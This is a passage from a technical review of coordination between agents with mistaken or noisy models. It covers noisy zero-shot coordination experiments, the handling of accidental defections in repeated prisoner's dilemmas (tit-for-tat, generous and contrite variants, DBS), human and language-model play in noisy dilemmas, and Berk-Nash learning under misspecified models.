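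Meta-trained agents did use the better-informed partner, as in the pairing of noise levels 0 and 5 described earlier. Their advantage appeared only in games with several steps. By the sixteenth round of the lever game, all pairings of meta-trained agents coordinated almost every time, while some pairings of fixed-noise agents, including levels 0 and 5, could still fail in the last round. Coordinated exploration was harder, and even meta-trained agents sometimes failed to coordinate by the final step.

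These comparisons use few agents. The main results use two agents per noise model and three noise models per game, and the additional results use three agents per noise model. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained eight agent teams for each version of an other-play program and found that cross-play scores tended to form separate clusters. In one version, three of the eight teams were noticeably weaker than the rest. A sample of only two or three agents can easily miss or overrepresent a cluster. Sampling is less likely to explain large differences, such as the one between self-play and the other schemes, than small ones.

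### Whether common knowledge has only moved up a level

Noisy zero-shot coordination assumes common knowledge of P(E), the distribution over tasks, and of the noise models, instead of common knowledge of the task itself. Developers who cannot agree on an earthquake simulator may also disagree about how likely different earthquakes are, or how badly each other's sensors perform. If they do, the original objection to assuming common knowledge of the task also applies to P(E) and the noise models.

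Anwar and colleagues reply that the new assumption is consistent with zero-shot coordination, which lets developers share high-level information but not low-level details. The assumption is weaker, since agents in the lever game need to share the mean and spread of the lever values and the two noise levels, but don't need to know any lever's value.

Anwar and colleagues also tested a version of the sixteen-round game in which each meta-trained agent received its own exact noise level but its partner's with a random error added. The error's standard deviation was 0.5 in one test and 2.0 in the other, and they report that the agents still coordinated well in both.

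This test is harder than it may appear, because deference fails when the agents disagree about whose readings are better. If their noise levels are spread evenly between 0 and 5, an error of 0.5 makes about 10% of pairs disagree, and an error of 2.0 makes about 32% do so. The trained agents' success suggests that they had learned a more flexible strategy than deference, perhaps switching when waiting failed.

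The test addresses only part of the objection, because the agents' models were wrong about only one number. Both agents still correctly assumed that errors were normally distributed, averaged zero and were independent. B's software might instead overrate every northern site, or make large errors only in heavy dust, and A might not have considered either possibility. The description also doesn't specify whether the agents trained with the errors of 0.5 and 2.0. If they did, they also shared the distribution of those errors. A developer can always include uncertainty about a noise model in a broader noise model, as meta-training does, but the agents must then share the broader model.

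In a second test, which concerned P(E), agents that trained on a uniform distribution of lever values coordinated about as often as agents that trained on the true distribution. Anwar and colleagues call this surprisingly robust and caution that it may depend on how similar the two distributions are. The lever game is also a lenient test, because when the levers are alike, a wrong belief about their average doesn't change their order, just as the correction for noise doesn't. If the levers were unlike, the wrong belief could change which one looked best.

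In practice, one developer may prepare for noise more thoroughly than another. Pairing a meta-trained agent with a fixed-noise agent was not markedly better than pairing two fixed-noise agents, apart from small gains in some cases, such as a slow and a medium agent in coordinated exploration. This need not contradict the earlier finding that a coin-tossing agent can coordinate with a partner that always repeats, because a fixed-noise agent has already trained with noise and may have learned to switch at random. If it switches half the time after a mismatch, the chance of meeting in the next round is one half whatever its partner does. A better-trained partner can then influence which lever they settle on, but not how soon they meet.

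Larger groups coordinated less well with and without noise, though the decline was more noticeable with noise. Anwar and colleagues could train groups of at most five. Noisy readings make some decline unavoidable. With two levers and noise level 2, the chance that n agents all prefer the same lever is 2/(n + 1), which falls from 2/3 for two agents to 1/3 for five. Agents with exact readings always prefer the same lever, so their decline must come from the difficulty of training larger groups. That difficulty probably accounts for some of the decline with noise as well.

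### Whether the experiments show that ignoring noise is harmful

In the abstract of an earlier workshop paper, *Noisy ZSC*, Anwar, Wan and colleagues (2023) explicitly claim that ignoring the noise can lead to worse coordination, "especially in iterated scenarios". They add that, to perform well, agents must use their noisy versions of the task, their knowledge of each other's noise models and their experience in the true task. The abstract gives no numbers.

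The 2024 experiments do not isolate this effect, because agents in all three training schemes saw noisy payoffs during training. Even the self-play agents were not noise-free in the sense used here. They could adapt to the noise and still fail with partners they had not trained with, because each pair had developed its own conventions. The comparison with noisy other-play therefore mostly measures the benefit of removing those conventions.

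A direct test would train agents by other-play on exact, shared payoffs and give them noisy readings only after training. It would then compare their losses with those of noise-aware agents over one round and over sixteen rounds.

One of the pairings reported in 2024 comes close to this. When an agent trains at noise level 0 with a partner at the same level, both choose the same lever once they have learned the game. The agent therefore has little reason to learn a useful response to a mismatch, and is in effect noise-free. As noted above, when such an agent met one trained at noise level 5, they could still be mismatched in the last round. The lever calculations predict this persistence, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single pairing, and the other agent was also wrong about its partner, having trained only with partners as noisy as itself.

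In the grid games, fixed-noise agents trained with a population of eight self-play agents. For meta-training, Anwar and colleagues added all the successful fixed-noise agents to this population, which brought it to between 9 and 18. Meta-trained agents therefore had both more partners and more varied ones, and either difference could have improved their scores.

With slow partners, meta-trained agents scored higher in coordinated exploration than fixed-noise agents and even self-play agents. Anwar and colleagues explain that training with faster partners made the meta-trained agents explore more, so they learned that the randomly placed mines were valuable and used any they came across. This suggests that the agents benefited from wider experience of the game rather than from reasoning about a partner's unknown speed.

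Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, separate these influences more clearly. In their task, two agents in a small grid earn a reward only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with new partners. With both new partners and new positions, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and varied positions. Partner variety can make a large difference even when no agent has a wrong model of the task, so the extra partners in Anwar and colleagues' meta-training could account for much of its advantage in the grid games.

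Training on varied tasks can also help agents coordinate with new partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that self-play with only one partner, over a wide range of generated tasks, produced agents that could coordinate with partners they had not trained with. Zhang and colleagues found that this was not enough in their grid game, where agents trained this way still formed incompatible conventions. In both studies, agents face unfamiliar tasks, but neither study gives two partners conflicting versions of the same task.

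Developers can also differ in their training code. Wolski and colleagues trained other-play agents for a cooperative card game with 22 versions of the code, which varied in network type, learning-rate schedule and similar details. Eleven versions produced competent teams. Partners from the same version averaged 4.89 points and partners from different versions 4.85, a difference well within statistical uncertainty. Differences in code therefore did little harm, at least for this game and method. But all the agents learned the same task, so the experiment did not test the effect of differences between developers' simulators.

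Some disagreements about a partner won't matter either. *Who Needs to Know?* (2023) shows that in cooperative games, information about a partner that affects the best response can be separated from information that doesn't. Drivers need to know which side of the road others use, but not exactly how they accelerate. Similarly, a fast agent in coordinated exploration needs to know whether its partner can reach the key, but an error about speed does no harm if it changes neither that conclusion nor which mine is chosen.

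### Whether agents learn to use what they have seen

In the repeated lever game, noise-aware agents gain their advantage by drawing conclusions from a partner's earlier choices. It's unclear how often trained agents do this, because they may find a convention that makes it unnecessary.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) describes a game in which each of four agents chooses an action and predicts the actions of the others. The team earns points for correct predictions. Agents can normally see what their two neighbours did in the previous step. Agents with memory averaged 9.97 points, but "blind" agents, which observed nothing, still averaged about 9 because they had learned fixed patterns of action that their partners could predict.

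These patterns failed with unfamiliar partners. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with programs that repeated a fixed cycle of actions, average scores fell to between 4 and 5 points, whether or not the remaining agents had memory or could see. They then trained new agents with the cycling programs from the start. Each program began an episode at a random point in its cycle, so agents could not anticipate it by following a fixed pattern. Agents with memory learned to identify and predict the cycle, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The same kind of network can therefore learn to infer what a partner is doing, but may not do so unless the training task requires it.

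In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked whether common test tasks require such reasoning. They trained agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios, with ten training runs for each setting. They also measured the conditional mutual information I(H; A | O), which is how much an agent's history H reveals about its action A beyond what its current observation O reveals. This information exceeded the level expected by chance in all 37 scenarios, but memory significantly improved the score in only 16.

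| Test tasks | Scenarios where memory improved the score | Scenarios where an agent's private information helped predict its partner's actions |
|---|---|---|
| MPE (agents moving in a simple plane) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX (simulated combat, two versions) | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| MaBrax (agents controlling parts of one body) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
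| Overcooked V2 (with hidden information) | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Hanabi and Overcooked are among the most common tests of zero-shot coordination, and in this study agents gained nothing significant from memory in either. Memory may still be useful in these games, because the study measured only what two standard learning methods found, and Tessera and colleagues note that these methods failed to make good use of memory in Hanabi. But a good score in these games is little evidence that an agent could detect an error in its model of the task from a partner's behaviour.

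Noisy observations also have little effect on agents that ignore them. Tessera and colleagues added random errors to the observations in two MPE scenarios, and performance fell more in the one where actions depended more on observations. In the lever game, a pair that always pulls lever 1 is unaffected by noisy readings, but it will never learn that another lever is better.

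## When accidents are taken for intentions in repeated games

In the lever game, the agents misread the payoffs. Agents can also know every payoff and still be wrong about the dynamics, for example by assuming that the other agent's actions are always carried out and observed as intended. If a gripper slips or a message gets lost, a partner may mistake the accident for a decision and respond to it. That response is deliberate, and it can provoke another.

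Researchers have studied this error mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. The usual payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Unlike the rescue robots, which share one reward, these players have separate scores and partly opposed interests. Each earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but their combined score is highest if both cooperate. In a repeated game, the prospect of retaliation can keep both cooperating. *Tit-for-tat*, the best-known retaliatory rule, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) calls it highly successful in games without accidents.

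### One accident between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose that A and B both play tit-for-tat and that A, while trying to cooperate in round 2, defects by accident.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect (accident) | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

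The players now take turns retaliating, much like two agents that keep swapping levers because each copies the other. Each player averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Only the defection in round 2 was an accident, but tit-for-tat retaliates against every defection in the same way.

The alternation lasts until another accident. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect and earn 1 point each per round until another accident starts the alternation again. The two mistakes are equally likely, so an accident during the alternation is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation.

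Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even when errors are arbitrarily rare. The long-run result follows from the rule itself. Let ε be the probability that a player's move comes out as the opposite of what the player intended. B's move in round 2 copies A's move in round 1, A's move in round 3 copies that one, and so on, and each copy is reversed with probability ε. By round n, a chain of copies that began with an intention to cooperate still shows cooperation with probability

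c = [1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ] / 2.

A second chain begins with B's intention in round 1, and the two chains never influence each other. For any error rate strictly between zero and one, c approaches 1/2, though more slowly when the error rate is lower. The players therefore spend a quarter of the time in each of the four outcomes, and each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round.

At an error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of the two moves goes wrong in a round is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average. Each player's expected loss is 0.01 points in the first round and climbs towards 0.75 points per round as uncorrected accidents accumulate. The loss grows because the players' false belief, though it becomes no less accurate over time, stops them from undoing its consequences.

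The long-run average is the same if players carry out their moves correctly but their partners misread them, because copying a misread move has the same effect as miscopying a correctly read one. But misreading means the players may disagree about what has happened, which makes their best strategies much harder to analyze.

### Generosity and contrition

A player can end the cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection. As Au and Nau recount, Molander proposed mixing tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperation, a strategy now called *generous tit-for-tat*. A generous player always intends to cooperate after its partner cooperates, and it cooperates with some probability g after a defection.

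If both players are generous, a move that follows a defection is cooperative with probability q = g(1 − ε) + (1 − g)ε, since the player either forgives and cooperates as intended, or intends to retaliate but cooperates by mistake. A move that follows cooperation is a defection with probability ε. In the long run, the share of cooperative moves is c = q/(q + ε), and each player's average score is 3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)². For ε = 0.01 and g = 1/3, q is 0.337, the share of cooperative moves is 97%, and the average score is 2.97.

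In the first round, generous players do no better than strict ones. The difference appears later, as these expected losses per player show. They are measured against 3 points per round, with an error rate of 1%:

| Rounds played | Points lost with tit-for-tat | Points lost with generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 108 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 707 | 30 |

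*Contrite tit-for-tat* relies on the player who caused the accident to restore cooperation, whereas generosity relies on the player who suffered it. After accidentally defecting in round 2, a contrite A would accept B's retaliation in round 3 and cooperate in round 4 instead of retaliating in turn. B would copy A's cooperative move from round 3, so both would cooperate again from round 4.

A third approach, called Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After A's accident, both players defect once and then both cooperate. If both players use the same rule and no other accident happens, the pair's combined loss from a single accident is:

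| Rule | Points lost by the pair |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 per round, without end |
| Pavlov | 5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 3 on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 |
| Tit-for-two-tats (retaliate only after two defections in a row) | 1 |

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov in tournaments, in simulations where successful strategies spread, and by mathematical analysis. They found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat even more effective against players that had. The strategies' rules suggest a reason: a generous player can end a cycle of retaliation whoever started it, while a contrite player corrects only its own accidents. If a strict tit-for-tat partner defects by accident, the contrite player retaliates, the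 partner retaliates in turn, and a cycle of alternating retaliation begins.

Contrition also requires a player to know that its own move went wrong. Au and Nau studied a version of the game in which neither player finds this out. If A tries to cooperate while B defects, and A's move is reversed, A believes it was exploited and B believes that both defected, so A sees no reason to be contrite.

### How much a player can afford to forgive

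A partner can exploit a generous player's forgiveness by defecting on purpose. If errors are very rare, a partner that always defects earns 5 points when forgiven, which happens with probability g, and 1 when not, for an average of 1 + 4g. This exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation when g is above 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation exploits the player more effectively. The partner earns 5 points when it defects and then, when it cooperates, 3 points if forgiven and 0 if not, for an average of (5 + 3g)/2. This exceeds 3 when g is above 1/3, so a player can safely forgive at most 1/3 of defections at these payoffs. Molander likewise concluded that some unconditional generosity is possible without a risk of exploitation.

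Tit-for-two-tats exceeds this limit. A partner that defects in every other round never triggers its retaliation and averages 4 points per round. Au and Nau note that TESTER, a program that could defect on every other move, beat tit-for-two-tats in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's second computer tournament. More generally, Timmermans (2021) finds in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* that the strategies that do best under noise are usually the most forgiving, which makes them easier to exploit.

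The limit of 1/3 also holds only when errors are very rare. More frequent errors weaken the link between a player's intentions and the partner's response, so defection carries a smaller penalty. The last column below gives the largest g at which no pattern of deliberate defection earns more than always trying to cooperate.

| Error rate | Cooperation if both use g = 1/3 | Average score if both use g = 1/3 | Largest safe g |
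|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 2.97 | 0.325 |
| 5% | 88% | 2.86 | 0.290 |
| 10% | 79% | 2.74 | 0.234 |

As the error rate rises, players need to forgive more but can forgive less without being exploited. At a 10% error rate, a partner that tries to alternate between cooperating and defecting averages 2.82 points against a player with g = 1/3, slightly more than each of two such generous players earns when paired. Above about 22%, a player gains by defecting deliberately even against strict tit-for-tat. A player that underestimates the error rate may therefore forgive too much to be safe from exploitation.

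The rescue robots would not face this limit. Because they share one reward, each can forgive every failure without encouraging more. They would still have to work out whether a failure happened by chance or because their models differ, since only the second kind will recur.

### Inferring whether a defection was an accident

A fixed forgiveness probability does not depend on the partner's record, but a noise-aware player can use that record as evidence. Suppose that B has cooperated for a long time, and A puts the chance that B has just switched to permanent defection at 1%. If moves go wrong 10% of the time, a defection is nine times as likely from a player who means to defect as from one who means to cooperate. After one defection, A should raise the chance of a real change to 8%, after a second in a row to 45%, and after a third to 88%. If moves go wrong only 1% of the time, A should put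 the chance at 50% after one defection and 99% after two. The number of defections A should tolerate therefore depends on the error rate. A noise-free player, which assumes that rate is zero, concludes from the first defection that B has changed.

Au and Nau's program, the Derived Belief Strategy or DBS, makes a similar inference without calculating these probabilities. It distinguishes four situations, according to what the two players did in the previous round, and learns how the partner behaves in each. It then works as follows:

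1. If the partner has recently made the same move several times running in a given situation, DBS adopts this as a fixed rule, such as "cooperates after we both cooperated".
2. If the partner breaks the rule, DBS keeps the rule for the time being and counts the violation.
3. If the partner follows the rule the next time the situation arises, DBS treats the violation as an accident and resets the count to zero.
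4. If the count exceeds a threshold, DBS concludes that the partner has changed and begins to learn new rules.
5. In every round, DBS uses its current rules to predict the partner's behaviour over the next 60 rounds and chooses the move with the best expected total.

The most successful version used a threshold of 4. Such a high threshold makes sense because clusters of accidents are common in long games. Au and Nau calculate that at an error rate of 10%, a player has an 84% chance of slipping in two consecutive rounds at some point in a game of 200 rounds, and a 16% chance of slipping in three. A high threshold also slows the response to a partner that really has changed. Au and Nau considered this delay worthwhile because they had found cooperation hard to restore once both players were defecting. The method also depends on partners that behave predictably, because a partner that acts at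 random follows no rule against which to detect an accident.

DBS played in a 2005 competition with 165 programs, games of 200 rounds and an error rate of 10%. Its best version came third with an average of 408.0 points per game, while tit-for-two-tats came 30th with 388.4 and tit-for-tat 33rd with 388.2. The two programs above DBS were each the "master" of a team in which 19 other programs gave up points to raise the master's score. The two teams as a whole averaged 379.9 and 351.7.

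Against the 105 programs that did not belong to such teams, the outcomes were as follows. The average scores are calculated from the percentages.

| Program | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the program defected | Both defected | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
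| DBS | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |

DBS and tit-for-two-tats achieved mutual cooperation about equally often, so waiting for a second consecutive defection before retaliating was enough for that. DBS did better because it was exploited less. Au and Nau also entered a program that learned about its partner from weighted averages of past moves and did not try to identify accidents. It finished around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two.

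DBS's placing probably overstates its strength a little, because Au and Nau entered 20 of the 165 programs, nine of them versions of DBS, and most of these cooperated with one another. But all nine finished in the top 25, which suggests that the result did not depend on a lucky choice of threshold.

A player that ignores the possibility of accidents can still come first. Tit-for-tat did so in a rerun of Axelrod's first tournament in which players misread 1% of moves, but it came sixth of 21 in a rerun of the second in which they misread 10%.

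### How people respond to possible accidents

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested whether people make this kind of allowance. They had 384 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. Each subject then met a new partner. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Subjects knew this rate and learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

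A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the treatment. Fudenberg and colleagues also ran the 8-point version with an error rate of 1/16 and with no errors. The table covers the last four games of each session.

| Error rate | Moves that were cooperative | Cooperated straight after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
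|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Subjects were much slower to retaliate when a defection could have been an accident, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. At an error rate of 1/16, this patience was enough to keep cooperation as common as it was without errors. At 1/8, cooperation was less common. It is unclear why subjects were somewhat less patient at this higher rate, when accidents were more likely.

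Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many subjects followed each of 20 strategies. They also simulated how well 14 strategies, including all the common ones and a few that exploit lenient partners, would do against that mixture. At a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats scored highest among the strategies that people used, with 29.7 points per game. Never cooperating again after a single defection scored 24.0, and always defecting scored 21.0. Yet nearly a quarter of subjects appeared to always defect. Because they rarely tried cooperating, they had little chance to learn that it would have earned them more points.

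Strict tit-for-tat scored 29.0 in the same simulation, only about 2% below the best and far better than theory predicts for two tit-for-tat players. The games were short, and most partners were lenient. When a tit-for-tat player meets someone who ignores isolated defections, the lenient player ends the cycle of retaliation, so a player who makes no allowance for accidents can benefit from a partner who does.

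The simulation also confirmed that lenient players can be exploited. A strategy that defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have scored 0.2% more than tit-for-two-tats, but there was no sign that people used it. When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, always defecting was the most common and most profitable strategy, and cooperation fell to 32%. Leniency was therefore profitable only when cooperation was valuable enough. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists one replication of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

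### Language models in noisy dilemmas

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied strategies written by ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for every style of prompt, and ChatGPT-4o turned all of them into programs. The programs played 1,000-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

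The prompts came in three styles. The default gave the rules and asked for a strategy, and the "refine" prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its answer. The "prose" prompt first described a situation such as a trade negotiation, without the language of game theory, and gave the rules only later. These are the average scores per round when two cooperative strategies met:

| Model | Prompt | Without noise | With 10% noise |
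|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Default | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Refine | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Prose | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refine | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prose | 2.64 | 2.51 |

At this error rate, two strict tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 points and two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89. ChatGPT-4o's strategies scored between these values. Two of Claude's three sets of strategies did worse than tit-for-tat, although their scores without noise were close to perfect. Willis and colleagues observed that Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals. This could explain part of the loss, because an accident changes the totals long after it happens, but they didn't isolate the effect of these comparisons. With both models, the prose prompt gave the lowest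 score without noise and the highest with it, so success without noise was a poor guide to which strategies would do well with it.

Language models that choose each move directly may also add noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares the models' play in ten-round games with standard rules such as tit-for-tat. Depending on the model, play departed from the closest rule in 7% to 21% of rounds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano at the upper end. The paper treats these rates as an estimate of execution error, but cautions that random reversals only roughly describe why a model departs from a rule. A partner that treated every departure as deliberate would make the same mistake as tit-for-tat.

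Evidence on how the models respond to a defection is less direct. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 tended not to forgive even one. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a language-model agent played a repeated game in which two players each set a quantity and earned less the more the other chose. The experimenters forced the opponent to raise its quantity to 5.625 in round 6, and the agent responded with 5.0. About 4.7 would have earned it the most under the game's profit formula, so it gave up some profit to retaliate. When they forced the opponent down to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75, the level at which the two earn most together. This pattern resembles tit-for-tat, but it comes from a single demonstration, and the experimenters imposed the opponent's conciliatory move as well as its defection.

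Players who can talk can also apologise for an accident. Au and Nau recall a British officer's account from the First World War, in which German artillery fired during an informal truce and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise. They argue that the British believed him because the apology fitted how his unit had behaved before.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested apologies in *From Apology to Action*, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told two copies of a model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise and, in one experiment, whether to offer compensation, and then chose its next move. After one copy had defected against the other, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini but not for Claude or Mistral. Mistral apologised even after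 it had been exploited, and then defected even when its opponent cooperated.

The experiment did not test whether a model can tell an accident from an intention, because it presented none of these defections as an accident and each scenario stood alone. In the compensation experiment, the copies also had no record of earlier rounds, so they could not check an apology against past behaviour as the British soldiers did.

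## When agents learn from experience with a wrong model

The tit-for-tat players of the last section never revised their belief that moves come out as intended. Most learning agents do revise their beliefs when results surprise them, but experience can correct a wrong model only if the agent considered the truth possible to begin with.

Suppose robot B records what happens on damaged staircases, 30% of which collapse. Its software allows for only two collapse rates, 5% and 50%, and starts by treating them as equally likely. If six of the first 20 staircases collapse, Bayes' rule makes the 50% rate about 125 times as likely as the 5% rate. If twelve of the first 40 collapse, the ratio exceeds 15,000. B becomes practically certain that the rate is 50%, which is 20 percentage points too high, and more data makes it more certain.

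Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, restate the general result, which Berk proved in 1966. In the long run, a Bayesian agent puts all its belief on whichever explanation it allows that has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For an event with true probability p and assumed probability q, this is

K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

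The divergence is 0.324 for B's 5% rate and 0.082 for its 50% rate, a difference of 0.242. After n staircases, the odds in favour of the better explanation are therefore roughly e^(0.242n).

A small error usually does little harm here. If B considered every possible rate but did not know that its detector missed one collapse in a hundred, it would settle on 29.7% instead of 30%. Frick and colleagues show that this robustness to small errors holds generally for a single agent whose observations do not depend on its actions.

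### When the agents' choices produce the data

Agents that act on their beliefs also influence what they observe next. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend Berk's result to this case. Each player i has a set of possible explanations θ, and each explanation gives the probabilities of the outcomes that would follow from i's own actions. The set may leave out the truth. A combination of strategies σ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if each player has a belief that meets two conditions:

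1. The player's strategy is the best one given this belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to explanations that minimise K_i(σ, θ), the divergence between the predicted and the actual outcomes, averaged over the actions that i takes and the private signals that i receives.

The second condition only requires each player's belief to be the best available fit to the data that all the players' strategies jointly produce, whereas a Nash equilibrium would require the belief to be correct. K_i leaves out actions that player i never takes, so the player can keep believing anything about them that its model allows.

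Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists in every game that meets their technical conditions, and that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) adds that the stable outcomes of many learning processes with wrong models are Berk-Nash equilibria. The theory assumes that players ignore how their actions affect the others' future play, so it does not cover the retaliation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

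An agent with a wrong model may not settle on a single action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. It would sell 34 units at the low price, earning 68, and 2 units at the high price, earning 20. The seller wrongly assumes that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by between 3 and 3.5 units, when the true figure is 4. After a long time at the low price, it concludes that it could sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100, but after a long time at the high price, it concludes that the low price is better. In the only equilibrium, it chooses its price at random, charging the low price with probability 35/36.

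### Two agents that overrate what they start with

An example with invented numbers shows how learning can increase a team's losses. Two agents choose efforts e₁ and e₂, and both receive the same output, which apart from random variation is

A + t(e₁ + e₂) − (e₁² + e₂²)/2.

A is what the team produces without effort, and t is the return on effort. Each agent's best effort equals t, whatever the other does. The true t is 4. Both agents know the formula for output and see each other's efforts. They treat t as something to learn, but they are certain that A is 6 points higher than it is.

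The agents begin with the correct estimate of t and each choose an effort of 4. They expect an average output of A + 22 and get A + 16. Because they do not question A, they can only attribute the shortfall to a lower return on effort, and infer that t is 4 − 6/(e₁ + e₂). Each then sets its effort equal to this estimate. In the table, they keep each effort level long enough for the random variation to average out, then revise their estimate from the latest results.

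| Stage | Effort of each agent | Average output | Loss per round | Return they infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | A + 16.00 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 3.25 | A + 15.44 | 0.56 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 3.08 | A + 15.15 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 3.03 | A + 15.05 | 0.95 | 3.01 |
| Limit | 3.00 | A + 15.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

If the agents used all their past results instead of only the latest, they would approach the same limit more slowly. The limit is a Berk-Nash equilibrium because an effort of 3 is best if t is 3, and with these efforts the agents predict an output of exactly A + 15.

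This is amplification, whereas the error in the lever game only persisted. The error about A stays at 6 points, but it causes a second error, about t, which grows as the agents act on their belief about t. If their efforts had been fixed at 4, they would have believed that t was 3.25 and lost nothing.

The agents also make each other's errors worse. If only one overestimates A, its partner's effort stays at 4 and its own settles at about 3.16. When both overestimate A, each reduces its effort, so the same unexplained 6 points are spread over less total effort. Each agent therefore infers a lower return than it would with a partner whose model was correct.

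| Overestimate of A | Final effort if one agent is wrong | Team's loss per round | Final effort if both are wrong | Team's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.74 | 0.03 | 3.73 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.46 | 0.14 | 3.41 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 3.16 | 0.35 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 2.65 | 0.92 | 0 | 16.00 |

If both agents overestimate A by D, a resting point must satisfy e² − 4e + D/2 = 0, which has no solution when D is above 8. With an overestimate of 9, effort keeps falling and reaches zero at the eighth revision, assuming it cannot be negative. Output then no longer depends on t, so the agents cannot discover that effort would be worthwhile. No value of t explains an output 9 points below their forecast, but the agents could notice this only if they were able to question A.

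### How an agent that doubts its model can find the error

An agent that allows for an error in A can separate the two causes by comparing results at different levels of effort. If it adds the known cost of effort back to the output, it gets A + t(e₁ + e₂), a straight line in total effort. In the first two stages of the example, total effort was 8 and then 6.5, which gives A + 32 and A + 26. The slope is 6/1.5, or 4, the true return. Both agents therefore have the data to correct themselves by the end of stage 2, and they fail to only because they never consider another value of A.

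An agent that begins to doubt A later may have to experiment, because recent results all come from the same effort. It could alternate between efforts of 2 and 4 while its partner stays at 3. The team then loses an extra half point per round on average. If output varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2, 32 rounds at each level are enough to estimate t with a standard error of 0.25, for a total loss of 32 points. Once both agents have corrected their models, the team gains 1 point per round and recovers the loss in another 32 rounds. If only the experimenter corrects its model, the gain is 0.65 points per round in the long run, and recovery takes about 50 rounds. In a short interaction, the agents would do better to leave the error uncorrected.

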